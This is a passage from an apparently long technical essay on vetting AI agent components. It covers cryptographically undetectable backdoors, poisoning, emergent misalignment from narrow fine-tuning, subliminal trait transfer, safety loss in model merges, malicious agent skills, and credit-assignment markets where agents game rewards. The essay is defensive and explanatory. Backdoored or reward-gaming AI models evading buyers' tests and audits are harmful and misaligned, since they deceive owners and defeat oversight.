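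To learn about inputs that nobody tried, the owner has to examine the component itself. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, limits how far a program can automate this. It applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever sending a file. A checker that gave the right answer for every program would solve a problem that Turing had already proved unsolvable:

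1. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a skill ever sends a file.
2. Take any program A, and write a skill that first runs A in isolation, where it can't send anything, and then sends a file.
3. This skill sends a file only if A eventually finishes.
4. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether A finishes. Turing proved that no program can work this out for every A, so the checker can't exist.

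*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. An auditor may therefore still settle the question for the one skill that an owner wants. A checker can also avoid accepting bad programs by rejecting everything it can't clear, though it will then reject some harmless programs too.

Ordinary neural networks are a further exception. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that such a network always finishes running and takes an input of fixed length, so in principle someone could check every input. In practice, even a 1,000-bit input has more possible values than anyone could try, a number with 302 digits. The obstacle for a single network is therefore the time a search would take, and cryptography shows how serious that obstacle can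 be.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that a supplier can plant a backdoor that no buyer could find in any practical amount of time. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as the company promised. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

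There are two main versions of the result:

| | Any classifier | Certain simple networks |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier controls | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What the buyer can examine | The model's answers to any inputs the buyer chooses | All the weights, the training data and the random numbers |
| What the buyer can't do | Find even one input on which the model differs from a clean one | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
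| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices are hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of everyday encryption assumes that such functions exist. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that finding short distances in them is too hard even for quantum computers, and have based newer encryption on this. If either assumption turned out to be false, the version of the theorem that relies on it would no longer hold, and a lot of encryption would fail too.

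The first version gets past every gate that compares scores. A buyer without the key can't find an input on which the two models differ, so even a million paired test runs would show no difference. A buyer who reads the weights might still notice something odd. The second version prevents that too, but it applies only to networks with a single hidden layer of a special kind, which are far simpler than a language model.

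*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to larger networks and language models. The method also assumes that a strong way of scrambling programs exists, and it applies where honest suppliers scramble their models too. A buyer can avoid this particular danger by refusing scrambled models.

Extra training by the buyer may also fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change at all under ordinary further training.

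A supplier who provides only training data has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret trigger rule can reach the model only through the labels on training examples. If training installs the rule, it has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, installing the rule and reconstructing it succeeded or failed together.

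This is reassuring in theory, but the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and finding those is usually the hard part. Kaneko's result also doesn't help a buyer of finished weights, because the supplier can alter the weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods clean a model whether or not it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods to washing hands, which people do without first checking for germs.

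A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a component should multiply by 7 in clock arithmetic with 101 numbers, so that 0 follows 100. Its supplier has made it give wrong answers for five of the numbers, including 8. The owner wants 7 × 8 but doesn't ask for it directly:

1. The owner picks a random number, say 60.
2. The owner asks for 7 × 68, which is 72 on this clock, and for 7 × 60, which is 16.
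3. Subtracting gives 72 − 16 = 56, the right answer.

Each question is equally likely to be about any of the 101 numbers, so the chance that either question is about a bad one is at most 10 in 101. A direct question about 8 would fail every time. The owner can repeat the procedure with other random numbers and take the most common answer, without knowing which inputs are bad.

The method works because the answer to one multiplication follows from the answers to others. Goldwasser and Shafer's team prove similar results for tasks whose true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for some yes-or-no tasks, such as those that a shallow decision tree can solve. They assume nothing about the supplied model except that it is accurate, which the owner can test. But if the true answers lack a suitable structure, cleaning a model can take as much work as training a new one. Nobody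 knows of such a structure for writing good code or answering customers, so the method doesn't yet help with language-model agents.

A more general defence is to run a classifier on several slightly altered copies of an input and average the results. This can cancel a backdoor that depends on a small change to the input. But the owner must know roughly how large that change is, and a supplier who knows how much noise the owner adds can design the backdoor to survive it. *TARE* (2026) reports that whether a practical defence removes a backdoor depends on the particular case as well as the method, so success against one backdoor is weak evidence that the defence will work against another.

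### Narrow training with broad effects

A component can harm the rest of the system even if its supplier isn't malicious. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that it wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A version trained on secure code did not show it.

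The most widely quoted rate of misaligned answers, 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model gave misaligned answers, and it is still alarming for a model whose training examples were all about code.

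Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two kinds of training. GPT-4o became misaligned again, and its rate of deceptive answers rose by 23.1 percentage points. Only two open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Three others became misaligned in one run.

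The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, when its answers to other questions were not yet significantly worse. Of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, five could have been stopped at a point where the model had at least 90% of the skill and a statistical test found no significant harm, though the test could have missed small effects. Stopping early is not an option for somebody who downloads an adapter that has already been trained.

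The kind of training data matters as well. Llama-3.1-70B became misaligned in only one of its two runs on insecure code. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the closely related Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty as it answered lowered the rate only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

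A single overall rate of bad behaviour can also hide which kinds of harm a model does. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate often had quite different problems. Training on the same questions with good answers barely changed these behaviours, so the bad answers were probably the cause. But each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

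A gate therefore needs to test a coding adapter on subjects far from coding and score each kind of harm separately. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards, which may help testers choose questions. Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some treatments only hide it, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when the context resembles its training.

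### Traits that pass through harmless data

Training data can carry a trait that isn't visible in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the data never mentioned owls. They called this *subliminal learning* and found that misalignment could spread in the same way.

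In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied when subliminal learning happens. Their teachers produced 10,000 number sequences for each animal, and a filter removed everything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers trained adapters on these sequences and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training.

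| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 19.9% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 95.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.7% |

The last two rows describe the same student. A gate that tested it with the wrong system prompt would record fewer mentions of wolves than before and miss an obsession that appeared in nearly every answer under the other prompt. Tests of an acquired component should therefore use the exact instructions the agent will have at work, and the owner should repeat the tests whenever those instructions change.

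Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was strongest for medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. They concluded that it is a fragile side effect of one training method. That may understate the risk, because other experimenters have since produced the effect with adapters of every size, and with full training, by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. The effect also extends beyond numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new training tasks tested, though unevenly. In a summarising task, a preference for whales passed on almost completely, but a preference for giraffes did not pass on at all.

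In these experiments the student usually started as a copy or near-copy of the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes a related effect between different families of models, in which normal-looking text passed on a favourable view of a subject such as New York City. So choosing data from an unrelated model probably lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. This matters because developers train many models partly on text that other models wrote, and reading the text isn't enough to find the traits it passes on.

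### Merging models

Owners can also merge two models' weights, for instance by averaging them. This takes much less compute than training, but the merged model's behaviour does not always fall between that of the two originals. Suppose a network's tendency to refuse harmful requests is the product of two weights. One original has weights of 1 and 1, and the other has −1 and −1, so both score 1. Averaging them gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged model has no tendency to refuse.

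Ordinary merges often do better than this example suggests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a test of all ten pairs from a pool of five specialised models, in which the merged models complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard set. This result is reassuring about plain requests but doesn't show how the models handle subtler ones. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports a small but important set of failures after simple merging, including borderline answers that a filter for toxic language would let through.

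The effect of a merge depends on which models the owner combines. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merges between a model trained to follow instructions and its earlier base version. As the base version's share grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell to about the base's own level of 43% to 60%, while knowledge of hazardous subjects hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, since the base model is already public and the merge is at least as safe as the base. Even if that is true, an owner who replaces the safety-trained model with the merge gets a model that is worse at avoiding toxic text.

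Sabotage is also possible. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), tampered models that behaved safely by themselves gave harmful responses at rates of up to 85.4% once merged. Testing the models separately would not have revealed this, so the owner has to test the merged model.

### Skills from strangers

Skills are easier to read than weights. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from a snapshot of 98,380 published skills and confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour, about one in 630. Some stole data and others took control of the agent. One group, which mostly imitated well-known brands, was behind 54.1% of the activity. The platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

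One in 630 is a minimum, because it counts only cases the researchers could confirm. The chance that a given download is malicious is a separate figure, because it depends on how many people install each skill. Other counts differ, partly because copies are hard to count. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 cases on one marketplace but counted each republished copy separately, and its researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged.

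Most of the attacks found so far are old ones in a new form. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills, of which 607 offered a harmless-looking task but first required the user or agent to install another program, which did the damage. A few rewrote the description of what the agent was, which could change the goal it uses to judge everything else.

Automated scanners help with the search. The scanner in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) was right about 83% of the skills it flagged that human reviewers could decide on. It found 82 skills that hid a harmful purpose behind useful functions. The 83% figure doesn't show how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

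A skill can also be dangerous without being malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates a skill's intent from the access it has. For example, a skill written in good faith to tidy folders may have permission to delete anything on the computer, so a mistake or a misleading file could do as much damage as an attack.

### Four remedies

Owners have several ways to protect a system from a component they can't fully test. None of them shows that the component is useful.

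| Remedy | What it can establish | Does this cover the whole system? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability audit | The patterns that the auditor looked for are absent | Only if the auditor examines the complete model, and only for the inputs tried |
| Proof-carrying code | The code obeys a written rule on every input | Only if the rule covers every route to the harm |
| Narrow interface | The component can't take the actions that the interface blocks | Yes for those actions, but not for the effects of its permitted answers |
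| Rebuilding from a trusted source | The supplier's copy is no longer in use | No |

An *interpretability audit* looks for signs of hidden behaviour in a model's weights or internal activity. There is some reason to think this can work in ordinary cases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that narrow training leaves readable traces in the difference between a model's activity before and after the training. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method that detects emergent misalignment during training by comparing weight changes with a known "misalignment direction", though so far only in models of up to 7 billion parameters. For training data, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that the weight changes some subliminal data would cause matched the trait researchers had put into the teacher model.

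These methods all compare the model with something the auditor already has, such as the original model or a known trait. An owner can make that comparison when they download an adapter for a model they already use, but often not when they download an unfamiliar model. Where the second version of the backdoor theorem applies, no practical audit can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even by inspecting its internals. An audit that finds something is therefore useful evidence, and much stronger evidence than an audit that finds nothing.

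*Proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, makes the supplier do the difficult work:

1. The owner publishes a rule, such as "never write outside this folder".
2. The supplier sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The owner's checker works out from the delivered code exactly what needs proving, then checks each step of the proof.
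4. The owner runs the code only if the proof passes.

If someone alters the code before it arrives, either the proof fails or the altered code still obeys the rule. But the proof covers only the delivered code, so the 607 skills that required another program could have passed with proofs about their own code, unless the owner demanded a proof for the other program too. Instructions in plain English can't come with a proof of this kind.

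A supplier of weights could instead prove that it ran an agreed training method on agreed data. Goldwasser and Kim's team consider this but warn that the buyer must also control or verify the random numbers used in training, and that the proof takes much more computation than the training. The proof also shows only how the supplier made the model. A model with emergent misalignment would pass, because the supplier would have trained it as agreed.

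A *narrow interface* limits what a component can do, whatever is inside it. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks every output of a model and replaces any that breaks a rule with a safe default. As long as the model always finishes and the filter's rule is right, no bad output gets through. They also show that this guarantee can fail when an agent calls its model repeatedly, because a series of outputs can do harm even if each one passes the filter. For example, one command might copy a private file to a shared folder and a later one might publish the folder. To prevent this, the filter has to judge the whole sequence.

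A component can do harm through its permitted answers, as could the model that could only choose items from a list. The loan model can only approve or reject, but the dishonest supplier wants false approvals. Narrow interfaces are most useful for components whose answers someone can check or whose mistakes do little harm.

The last remedy is to *rebuild* the component, which is often the best choice for a short skill. The owner can read what the skill does and write a new version without any steps or extra programs that the task doesn't need. Most owners can't rebuild a large model, but many could retrain a small adapter on data they trust, using their own random numbers. Retraining removes anything the supplier hid in the weights. It doesn't prevent emergent misalignment, which can come from honest training, or subliminal learning if another model wrote the data. The owner therefore also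 has to know where the data came from and test the rebuilt component like any other.

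## Measuring and rewarding what a component adds

Testing a rebuilt component shows whether the whole system does better with it than without it. When a system has dozens of parts, its owner also needs to know how much each part contributes to the result to decide which ones to keep. Some designs reward parts for their contributions by giving them more influence over the system.

### Ablation and the Shapley value

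Engineers usually measure the marginal contribution of an installed part by *ablation*. They remove the part, run the system again and see how the score changes. This is simple, but the result depends on which other parts are in the system.

Suppose skill A makes an agent plan at length and skill B makes it check every step. Each skill helps on its own, but together they use up most of the agent's time for the task.

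| Skills installed | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60 |
| A | 70 |
| B | 68 |
| A and B | 62 |

A adds 10 points to the bare system and takes 6 away from a system that has B. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out a team's winnings, averages over such cases. It adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and takes the average of what each part adds when it joins:

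- **A first, then B:** A adds 10 and B takes away 8.
- **B first, then A:** B adds 8 and A takes away 6.

A's Shapley value is (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 2, and B's is (8 − 8) ÷ 2 = 0. They add up to 2, the gain from 60 to 62. Shapley values always add up to the whole gain, a property that *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists under its usual name, *efficiency*.

With n parts, the formula is

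φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v is the system's score with those parts installed. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

### Which number should decide

Suppose the agent already has A and scores 70. Installing B would lower the score by 8 points, even though its Shapley value of 0 makes it look harmless. The Shapley value is an average that includes the case in which B joins an agent without A, which is not the agent the owner has. Whether to install a component should therefore depend on its marginal contribution to the current system.

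Removal needs similar care. If the agent has both skills, ablation gives −6 for A and −8 for B, so removing either one raises the score, but removing both would bring it back down to 60. The owner should remove B, the worse of the two, and then measure A again. Ablation can also mislead when components are duplicates. If the agent scores 70 with either or both of two search tools and 60 with neither, ablating each tool separately shows no loss, but deleting both lowers the score by 10 points. Each tool's Shapley value is 5, which is a useful warning against deleting both.

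A gate can reach a poor result even when it measures marginal contribution correctly. If B arrives first, it adds 8 points and the gate accepts it. The gate then rejects A, which would lower the score from 68 to 62, so the agent scores 2 points less than it would with A alone. Testing A as a *replacement* for B would fix this. But swapping existing parts doesn't help when a component's value depends on something that nobody has built yet, as with the new memory format, which has no code to read it yet. The format's marginal contribution today is accurate but doesn't include what the format would make possible later.

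### Rewards that follow the global score

In the late 1990s, David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and others at NASA worked on systems in which each part learns from its own reward. They called such a system a *collective intelligence* and asked which rewards would stop the parts from working against each other. Their central condition is that a reward be *factored*, which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains informally as meaning that the overall system benefits whenever the reward rises.

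Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, give the exact version. Let z be the behaviour of all the parts and G(z) the global score. The reward g_i of part i is factored if, for any z and z′ that differ only in what part i does,

g_i(z′) ≥ g_i(z) exactly when G(z′) ≥ G(z)

Paying every part the global score itself meets this condition, but a part in a large system can then hardly tell its own effect from everyone else's. The *difference reward* removes most of that noise:

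D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z without i)

It is also factored, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Part i changes its behaviour and nothing else changes, so z becomes z′.
2. "z without i" and "z′ without i" are the same thing, because they differed only in the behaviour that has now been deleted. They have the same score.
3. Subtracting one difference reward from the other therefore leaves D_i(z′) − D_i(z) = G(z′) − G(z).

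The part's reward rises or falls by exactly as much as the global score. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, this is true whichever fixed behaviour replaces the missing part, so a designer could compare a new module with a default one instead of with nothing.

Step 2 can fail if the part has influenced the others. When a planner writes a bad plan and a coder follows it, deleting only the plan leaves the bad code in place, which understates the harm the planner did. Wolpert and colleagues therefore also delete everything the part affected. They don't work out what the other parts would have done instead, so they don't need to run the system again. However, this method requires knowing what the part affected, which is hard to trace among language-model agents that read each other's messages.

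Shapley values are not factored. Suppose a developer changes A so that the agent scores 76 with A alone and 60 with both skills. A's Shapley value rises from 2 to (16 − 8) ÷ 2 = 4, even though the agent's score with both skills falls from 62 to 60. A's difference reward with both skills also falls, from −6 to −8. A component that learned from Shapley values could be rewarded for working better without its actual partners.

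### The crowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested three rewards on a simulated bar. Every week, 168 agents each picked one of seven nights to attend. A night was worth most with six visitors and almost nothing when crowded. There were far too many agents for every night to have six visitors, so the best arrangement put six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total worth of about 13.2. Each agent's only information was the rewards from its own earlier choices.

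| Reward for each agent | Typical total value after 2,000 weeks |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
| The total value of all seven nights | 6.01 |
| The difference reward | 13.05 |

Agents rewarded with the global total eventually found the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. Agents rewarded with equal shares did badly however long they learned, because an agent that joins a busy night still gets its share, while most of the resulting loss falls on everyone else there.

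These shares add up exactly to the global score, just as Shapley values add up to the whole gain. Rewarding agents with their shares doesn't lead them to raise the global score, as the bar example shows, though it seems fair and is a sensible way to divide a bonus.

The difference reward also has gaps, because the proof covers only one part changing at a time. Adding A alone to the bare agent raises its score from 60 to 70, and adding B alone raises it to 68. If the two decisions are made at the same time, both skills may be added on the basis of these gains, but the agent then scores only 62. The system can also settle on a second-best arrangement. With only B, the agent scores 68, and neither adding A nor removing B would raise the reward of the skill being changed.

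### The bucket brigade

A difference reward needs an estimate of what would have happened without each part. An internal market avoids the need for that estimate by having the parts pay one another. John Holland designed an early one, the *bucket brigade*, for programs made of many simple rules.

In Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, each rule has a condition, an action and a *strength*, which estimates how useful the rule is. The action posts a message, and messages can satisfy the conditions of other rules. The market works as follows:

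1. Every rule whose condition is satisfied makes a bid. The bid is a small constant times the rule's strength, times a measure of how specific its condition is.
2. The highest bidders act, and each one's strength falls by the amount of its bid.
3. The bid goes to the rules whose messages satisfied the winner's condition. If there are several, they share it equally.
4. When the environment pays a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

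Suppose a rule always bids a tenth of its strength and receives a reward of 50 each time it acts. At a strength of 100, it passes its bid of 10 back to the rule that set up its action and ends up with 140. Its strength keeps growing until its bid equals the reward, at a strength of 500. By then it passes back 50 each time, and the earlier rule's own bids grow too. Credit therefore moves back along the chain by about one step per repetition. A rule that stays active throughout a long plan can shorten this process by linking the beginning directly to the reward.

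Holland considered a rule that would "parasitize" a later rule by posting the message that the later rule needs, without doing the other work it depends on. He argued that the parasite would go broke, because it pays its own bid each time but receives nothing when the later rule can't act, which happens often.

That argument fails if the parasite is active at the same time as the useful rule. Both have posted the right message, so each collects half of the payment. Holland mentions this case but does not resolve it. His equal division of rewards has the same weakness, because a rule can earn a share just by being active when the reward arrives. H59 did much the same thing in Eurisko when it put its name on other rules' discoveries.

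### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum tried to close these loopholes with a stricter market, which he named Hayek after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Each agent in the market is a short program with some money. Baum claimed in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that a new agent could enter if and only if it had a greater expected utility than its direct competitors.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe the mature design. One agent at a time owns the whole world, meaning the problem in its present state. Only the owner may act on it. The agents then bid for it, and the highest bidder pays the owner, takes over and acts. Whoever owns the world when the problem is solved collects the reward. Here is an invented example with a reward of 20:

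| Agent | Pays for the world | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 12 from the second agent | 7 |
| Second | 12 | 18 from the third agent | 6 |
| Third | 18 | 20 as the reward | 2 |

The profits add up to 15, which is the reward minus the first bid. Payments between agents cancel out because what one agent pays, another receives. So if no other agent makes a losing deal, a newcomer can profit only by increasing what the world pays the group.

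A parasite can't profit from the other agents' work. If it outbids the second agent by paying 13, does nothing and resells the world, it loses 1, because the world is no closer to a solution and the second agent still offers only 12. Agents that keep losing money disappear, while rich ones create mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits.

The argument depends on three conditions: everything has an owner, every sale is voluntary, and no sale creates or destroys money. It also depends on the other agents bidding sensibly. These agents start out as random code, so Baum and Durdanovic relied on bankruptcy to remove the ones that bid badly.

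### What Hayek achieved

Hayek's main test was Blocks World, in which a program has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks between three piles. The program is rewarded only when the copy is complete. When Baum and Durdanovic gave the agents a function that counts the correctly placed blocks, Hayek's best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks 200 blocks high, using hundreds of agents in sequence. Neural networks with the same function reached stacks of eight blocks. Without the function, Hayek reached about 50 blocks and the networks reached four. Baum and Durdanovic ran the rival methods themselves, and specialists might have got better results from them, but the difference is very large.

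Hayek did less well on other problems. On Rubik's cube, it solved 80% of cubes scrambled by 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled by 30, but stopped improving after a few days. In Rush Hour, a sliding-car game, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across several runs, but no single set of agents solved more than nine.

The runs in which Baum and Durdanovic broke their own rules are more relevant to vetting. When they chose the winner of each auction at random, with better odds for higher bids, Hayek never got past six blocks. When money could enter from nowhere, the agents learned to collect it and stopped solving problems. Bugs in the program caused this more than once. This is good evidence that Hayek's results depended on the market's accounting, and a warning that one small error in the accounts can ruin them.

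Baum and Durdanovic also tried rewarding agents for creating other useful agents, which would give credit for later improvements. These creators did 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced their products with random mutations. But they needed so much computing time that the system did no better than one without them.

The market tests new agents on live problems, and Baum and Durdanovic report that these agents often caused failures. A bad agent runs out of money only after it has acted. That is acceptable when the problem involves toy blocks, but it would be a poor way to test a module that can delete files.

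### Later markets

In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber found a later version, Hayek4, "rather difficult to reproduce". Baum and Durdanovic had reported that it discovered five rules that together solve Blocks World problems of any size. When Kwee and colleagues typed in those five rules, their version built stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 problems. When it had to find the rules itself, it usually got stuck at a height of about five. They had changed a few details, including the size of the rewards, which may explain some of the difference from Baum and Durdanovic's result.

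One of their tests started with the five good rules and let the agents create children, with mutation switched off. Progress slowed sharply, probably because the system set new agents' bids slightly above the rest, so they always won their first auctions. A market that gives every newcomer a trial loses some progress to those trials.

The theory has improved since then. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a version that uses Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Its designers proved that if no agent can gain by changing its own strategy, the agents together follow the best possible policy. The proof doesn't show that agents will reach this state by learning.

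*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the Hayek machine to language models. Its agents all use the same frozen model and differ only in their instructions. Each agent has a fixed price and a condition that determines when it bids, and each pays rent. Corrected versions replace bankrupt agents, and rich agents produce variants.

On school mathematics problems, the headline result is a rise from 15.9% to 57.0% for agents limited to short answers and narrow roles. A single unrestricted agent with the same model scored 51.9%. But 57.0% was the best result, and the average was 43.9%, which is worse than the single agent. The financial research results look better, and they include tests with pieces of the market removed:

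| Version | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Rich agents produce no variants | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of bankrupt agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single unrestricted agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |

The auction accounts for only 4.5 points of the average. Most of the benefit seems to come from replacing poor agents and copying rich ones, though both depend on the market's record of each agent's wealth. The fixed prices also weaken Baum's argument, since an agent that can't lower its bid in a hopeless situation will sometimes make a losing deal.

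### Undoing changes that don't pay

Marginal contributions leave out a change's effect on later changes, which Schmidhuber's *success-story algorithm* is meant to include. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997), a learner modifies itself freely and saves what it needs to undo each change. From time to time, the algorithm checks whether reward has come in faster since the latest surviving change than since the one before it. If it hasn't, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks the one before.

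If R(t) is all the reward up to time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the surviving changes, every check ends with

R(t) ÷ t < [R(t) − R(t₁)] ÷ (t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)] ÷ (t − t₂) < …

Suppose a learner has earned 50 points by time 100 and then makes change A. By time 200 it has 110 points. It has earned 0.60 points per unit of time since A, which is above its lifetime rate of 0.55, so the algorithm keeps A. The learner now makes change B, and by time 300 it has 165 points. The rate since B is 0.55, which is below the rate since A of 115 ÷ 200 = 0.575, so the algorithm undoes B. It then compares the rate since A with the lifetime rate, which is still 0.55, and keeps A.

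The rate since A includes everything that happened later, so A gets credit for improvements it made possible. Time spent on learning also counts, which penalises a change that makes the learner think for too long. Schmidhuber's *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* describes an agent that stays ready throughout its life to undo any earlier self-modification.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm on a maze with seven goals, which they introduced in stages from easy to hard. The learner searched for short programs that reached each goal, and after each success it made the instructions it had used more likely. At the best learning rate for each condition, the learner needed 873,000 steps in total with the algorithm and 1,820,000 without it. At the end, 63 changes to the learner's probabilities were still in force with the algorithm, compared with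 996 without it.

In one case, the learner had become so biased towards the simplest program for reaching the fifth goal that it had trouble finding one for the sixth. It stopped earning reward, and the algorithm undid the recent changes until the search could progress. A gate that tested each change only on the fifth goal would have approved them all.

The weakness is that the algorithm has only one number for each change, the reward rate since then, and no second copy of the system to compare it with. It therefore can't separate a change from whatever else happened at the time:

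- **Easier or harder tasks.** If users start to send simpler requests, a useless change survives. If the requests get harder, the algorithm removes useful ones.
- **Neighbouring changes.** Changes made between two checks share one figure, so a useless rule can survive because a good one arrived with it.
- **Old mistakes.** The algorithm always starts with the newest change. It can't take out a bad early change and leave the good later ones in place.

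The success-story algorithm would remove an agent's latest rules if its performance fell as rules accumulated, as Luna's may have, regardless of which rules were at fault. The algorithm seems best as a backup to a gate that runs proper comparisons, for software changes that the owner can really reverse.

### The cost of counterfactuals

Comparisons of this kind soon require a large number of runs. With ten parts, ablating each one in turn means testing 11 versions of the system, including the complete one. If each version needs 2,000 runs, about what the earlier example required to confirm a small gain, the total is 22,000. Exact Shapley values need all 1,024 combinations, or about two million runs. For the 70 rules in Luna's file, there are more than 10²¹ combinations. An owner can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which parts could be added, but this adds sampling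 error to the noise in the scores.

Researchers who train teams of language models have the same difficulty. If every model gets the team's reward, one that contributes nothing learns that doing nothing pays. Several recent methods use Shapley values to prevent this:

- *Shapley-Coop* (2025) redistributes rewards among self-interested agents to make cooperation worthwhile. It acknowledges that an agent often can't see the long-term payoff of its contribution, which makes the values hard to measure.
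- *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) turns each model's share of a success or failure into a signal for further training.
- *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does something similar for teams that plan and use tools.
- *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* divides credit among the actions within one episode. It asks what would probably have happened in that same episode if some of the actions had been different.

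*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes Shapley values as requiring too much computation for long texts. Its method estimates what the team would have done without a given model mostly from answers the models have already produced, so they generate little or no extra text. The paper also rejects methods that assume a better contribution from one agent always improves the team's result, because a message's effect depends so much on its context. Skills A and B show why that assumption is unsafe.

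Rough estimates of what a component adds may be good enough. *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic* reports that simulated routers trained on a difference reward delivered packets faster than routers that always took the shortest path. They did so even when each had to estimate its reward from local information, while the shortest-path routers had full knowledge of the network. But a router's effect on delays is far easier to estimate than the effect of one paragraph on a long piece of work.

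### Parts that make themselves necessary

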